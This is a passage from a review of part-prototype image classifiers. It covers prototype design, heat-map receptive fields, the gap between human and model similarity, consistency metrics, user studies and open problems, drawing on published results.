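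Perpendicular prototypes also have drawbacks. Real patches are rarely perpendicular, so the prototypes generally can't all be training patches. The basic score also depends only on the space the prototypes span, so rotating them within that space doesn't change it. Jia and colleagues add learned weights, which remove part of this freedom, and two penalties that favor prototypes with small, separate areas of activity.

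### Text and frozen models

Of the 53 papers in the review by Elhadri and colleagues, 42 are about images and only two about text. ProtoryNet, a prototype classifier for text, prunes rarely used prototypes after training. In images, a part of an object is a natural choice of prototype, but what a prototype should be in text is less clear. The review discusses one proposal that borrows conditions from linguistics, such as requiring a prototype to be an affirmative declarative sentence with an active verb.

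Recent work on images increasingly leaves a large pretrained model unchanged and trains only the part that uses prototypes. *Tell me why* (2025) describes one such model, ProtoFM, which adds only 1.3 million trainable parameters to frozen DINOv2 or OpenCLIP features. With DINOv2, ProtoFM identified car models more accurately than a linear classifier on the same backbone. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) also uses DINOv2 features. With five prototypes per class, its method beat earlier ones by 3.5 to 8.9 percentage points on a measure of how distinct the prototypes are.

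ProtoQuant, from February 2026, first learns a codebook of prototypes without using class labels. It assigns each image patch to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity and moves that prototype closer to the patch. It then freezes the backbone and the prototypes and trains the class weights. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it was less accurate than an ordinary classifier by 2.0 points on birds, 0.8 on cars and 1.0 on dogs, but 2.6 points more accurate on flowers.

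Janusz and colleagues describe these prototypes as grounded in the training data, but the prototypes are averages of that data, like k-means centroids, rather than actual examples from it.

### Heat maps and what the activations can see

To show a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. This assumes that each activation describes the part of the image at the same position. Carmichael and colleagues object that nothing in the method guarantees this. An activation's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. In most of the backbones in earlier work, it covers the entire image on average, and even in VGG19 it covers about 70%. A box around a bird's head may therefore leave out pixels that contributed to the match.

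Their answer, PixPNet, takes activations from a layer with smaller receptive fields and calculates exactly which pixels each one can depend on. They tested the resulting heat maps by starting with random noise and restoring the original image's pixels, highest-ranked first. In a VGG16 backbone with an average receptive field of 16% of the image, the similarity score recovered after 7% of the pixels were restored. With the old way of drawing heat maps, the same model needed 36%. Accuracy was 76.4% with this smaller field, compared with 79.8% when the activations came from a later VGG16 layer with a field of 53%.

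A large receptive field means that distant pixels could matter, but it doesn't show that they do. Even so, PixPNet's remedy doesn't suit models such as DINOv2, whose attention layers let every patch affect every other. Distant patches do have an effect in practice. For example, DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts are active on patches around a rabbit because the rabbit is there.

Where architecture can't rule out the problem, a test can look for it. The Spatial Misalignment benchmark changes an image's background and measures how much the prototypes respond. Janusz and colleagues report these results, in which lower scores mean less change:

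| Model | Change in activation | Change in location | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 6.8 | 11.7 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.11 | 0.37 | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 0.07 | 20.3 | 85.2% | 84.9% |

ProtoQuant loses the least accuracy. The change in activation is a less reliable guide than accuracy, since InfoDisent does almost as well as ProtoQuant on it but loses 16 points of accuracy. A sharp softmax also keeps many scores close to 0 or 1, which can hide changes in the underlying similarity. The location that ProtoQuant's transformer version highlights still moves a good deal, so readers can't yet rely on it. Janusz and colleagues attribute this movement to current ways of visualizing prototypes.

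### Similarity to the network and to a person

"This looks like that" is a useful explanation only if the two patches also look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, gave examples where they don't. They added noise too faint for people to notice to bird photographs in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a head prototype to the bird's head. The model then matched the prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. It still classified the images correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch.

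Their other experiment is closer to an everyday problem. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, left the rest uncompressed, and trained ProtoPNet on all of them. For test images from the 100 species, similarity scores were high when the images were compressed and dropped sharply when they weren't, although people can barely see the difference. The model was partly recognizing compression, but its explanations showed birds' heads and wings.

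Carefully designed noise can fool most neural networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that this half of their result is not very surprising. They found that training on such noise and on varied images makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate. They urge caution in fields such as medical imaging, where a person may not notice that an explanation is wrong, but they don't reject prototypes.

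Nauta and colleagues respond to the similarity gap by explaining each match. They change the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of an image and measure how much the similarity score falls at the same patch. If changing the hue lowers a score from 5.0 to 3.2, hue has an importance of 1.8 for that match. Hue's overall importance for a prototype is the average drop over the training images, weighted by their original similarity scores so images without the relevant part have little effect.

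This corrected some natural misreadings. Hue mattered much more than shape for one prototype that showed a webbed red foot, which a person might assume detected webbed feet. Its closest matches from other species were also red feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but it responded to the dark and light stripes around the eye, so it also matched birds with black eyes.

The scores depend on how strong each change is. Nauta and colleagues tuned the changes so that all five move activations by the same average distance, but reducing texture may also alter shape slightly. They also say the scores don't differ significantly between training and test images, yet they report extremely small p-values, which would normally indicate a significant difference. A more basic limit is that the method only tests properties someone has thought of. None of the five is JPEG compression, so without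 an added test, the method might have missed the problem that Hoffmann and colleagues created.

### Prototypes that mark different parts

A prototype that marks the head in one photograph and the belly in the next is hard to interpret. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how often this happens, using bird photographs with labels for 15 body parts. For each test image $x$ of the prototype's class, they center a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the point where the prototype is most active and record which labelled parts it contains. Let $o_i(x)$ be 1 if part $i$ is in the box and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be its average over the class's test images. The prototype is consistent if

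$$\max_i a_i \ge 0.8,$$

which means that at least one part is in the box in 80% or more of the images. A model's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the box contains exactly the same parts after adding random noise to the image.

The table shows the range of each score across five backbones.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
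|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3% |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5% |

More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the test with every backbone. TesNet, which encourages the prototypes of each class to be perpendicular, did much better. Huang and colleagues propose a model in which each class's score uses only its own prototypes. If the score also used other classes' prototypes, a wing prototype for one sparrow species would have to not respond to the nearly identical wing of another. They also train the deep layers to preserve the spatial pattern of similarities found in the shallow layers. This model was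 more accurate than the ordinary classifier with every backbone, so better prototypes needn't lower accuracy.

The consistency score also depends on how one draws the heat map. When Carmichael and colleagues replaced the old heat maps with their own and left the prototypes unchanged, the score of a VGG16 model rose from 44 to 70, while that of one ResNet-50 model fell from 54 to 48. The score is also based on the assumption that a good concept is a body part. A prototype for yellow feathers could mark the wing in one photograph and the breast in another, and fail the test despite having a clear meaning.

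### Studies with users

The most direct test is to ask people to use the explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that show heat maps. Participants saw bird photographs without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73% of the correct predictions but also 54% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66% and 63%. In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the right class. They succeeded 55% of the time with ProtoPNet, 34% with ProtoTree, and 71% with Grad-CAM, which highlights important areas without showing any examples. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.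 The figures for this second task come only from images that the models classified correctly.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings correlated at only 0.06 with the model's scores, so the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues showed with selected images also appears in ordinary use. Participants still valued explanations. In low-risk settings, they would on average prefer a model without them only if it were at least 6 percentage points more accurate, and in high-risk settings the required gain rose to 11 points.

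Davoodi and colleagues criticize the design of *HIVE*. Fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people understand the scale differently, and ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes can include parts that barely activated the prototype. *HIVE* also hid the activation values that the model uses. They ran their own study of six part-prototype models, with precise outlines and simpler choices, and asked three separate questions:

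| Model | Prototype shows a relevant part | Prototype and matched patch are similar | Participants predict the model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95% | 43% | 93% |
| ProtoTree | 90% | 35% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 66% | 40% | 96% |
| ProtoPool | 61% | 32% | 49% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60% | 35% | 90% |
| SPARROW | 52% | 37% | 85% |

The results in the last column look far better than those from *HIVE*, but the task was easier. Participants saw a class number and a confidence level beside each of the ten most active prototypes, so they could often find the answer by adding up the evidence for each class. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every image for which ten prototypes weren't enough to reproduce the decision. Their study shows that people can follow the model's scoring, while Kim and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people notice mistakes. The results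 in the middle column are consistent with *HIVE*, since even for the best model, participants accepted fewer than half of the matches as similar.

### What remains unsolved

Elhadri and colleagues conclude that part-prototype models have not become a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after training. Nobody knows how to choose the number of prototypes. A small set is easier to read, while a larger one lets the model learn more specific parts. Training involves several stages and many settings. Separate runs can also produce different prototypes, much as separate runs of a sparse autoencoder can produce different features. Projection doesn't prevent this, because the prototypes in each run can end up near different training patches.

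The review also finds no agreed way to judge the explanations, and few studies involve experts working on real tasks. Most models assign a single label to a fairly small image, whereas a medical scan may contain millions of pixels and several findings. The review lists weak predictive performance as another problem, although results from Huang and colleagues and recent models with frozen backbones suggest that the gap is now small, at least for recognizing birds and similar categories.

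Prototypes can still reveal mistakes that accuracy scores don't. In one study the review describes, PIP-Net learned to classify skin lesions partly from colored patches that appeared only in photographs of benign ones. The prototype showed the patches, so a person could see the shortcut. ProtoPDebug lets users flag such prototypes, then retrains the model to avoid them. This works when the shortcut is visible and the prototype shows little else. It wouldn't have helped with the compressed bird photographs, where the prototypes looked like ordinary heads and wings.
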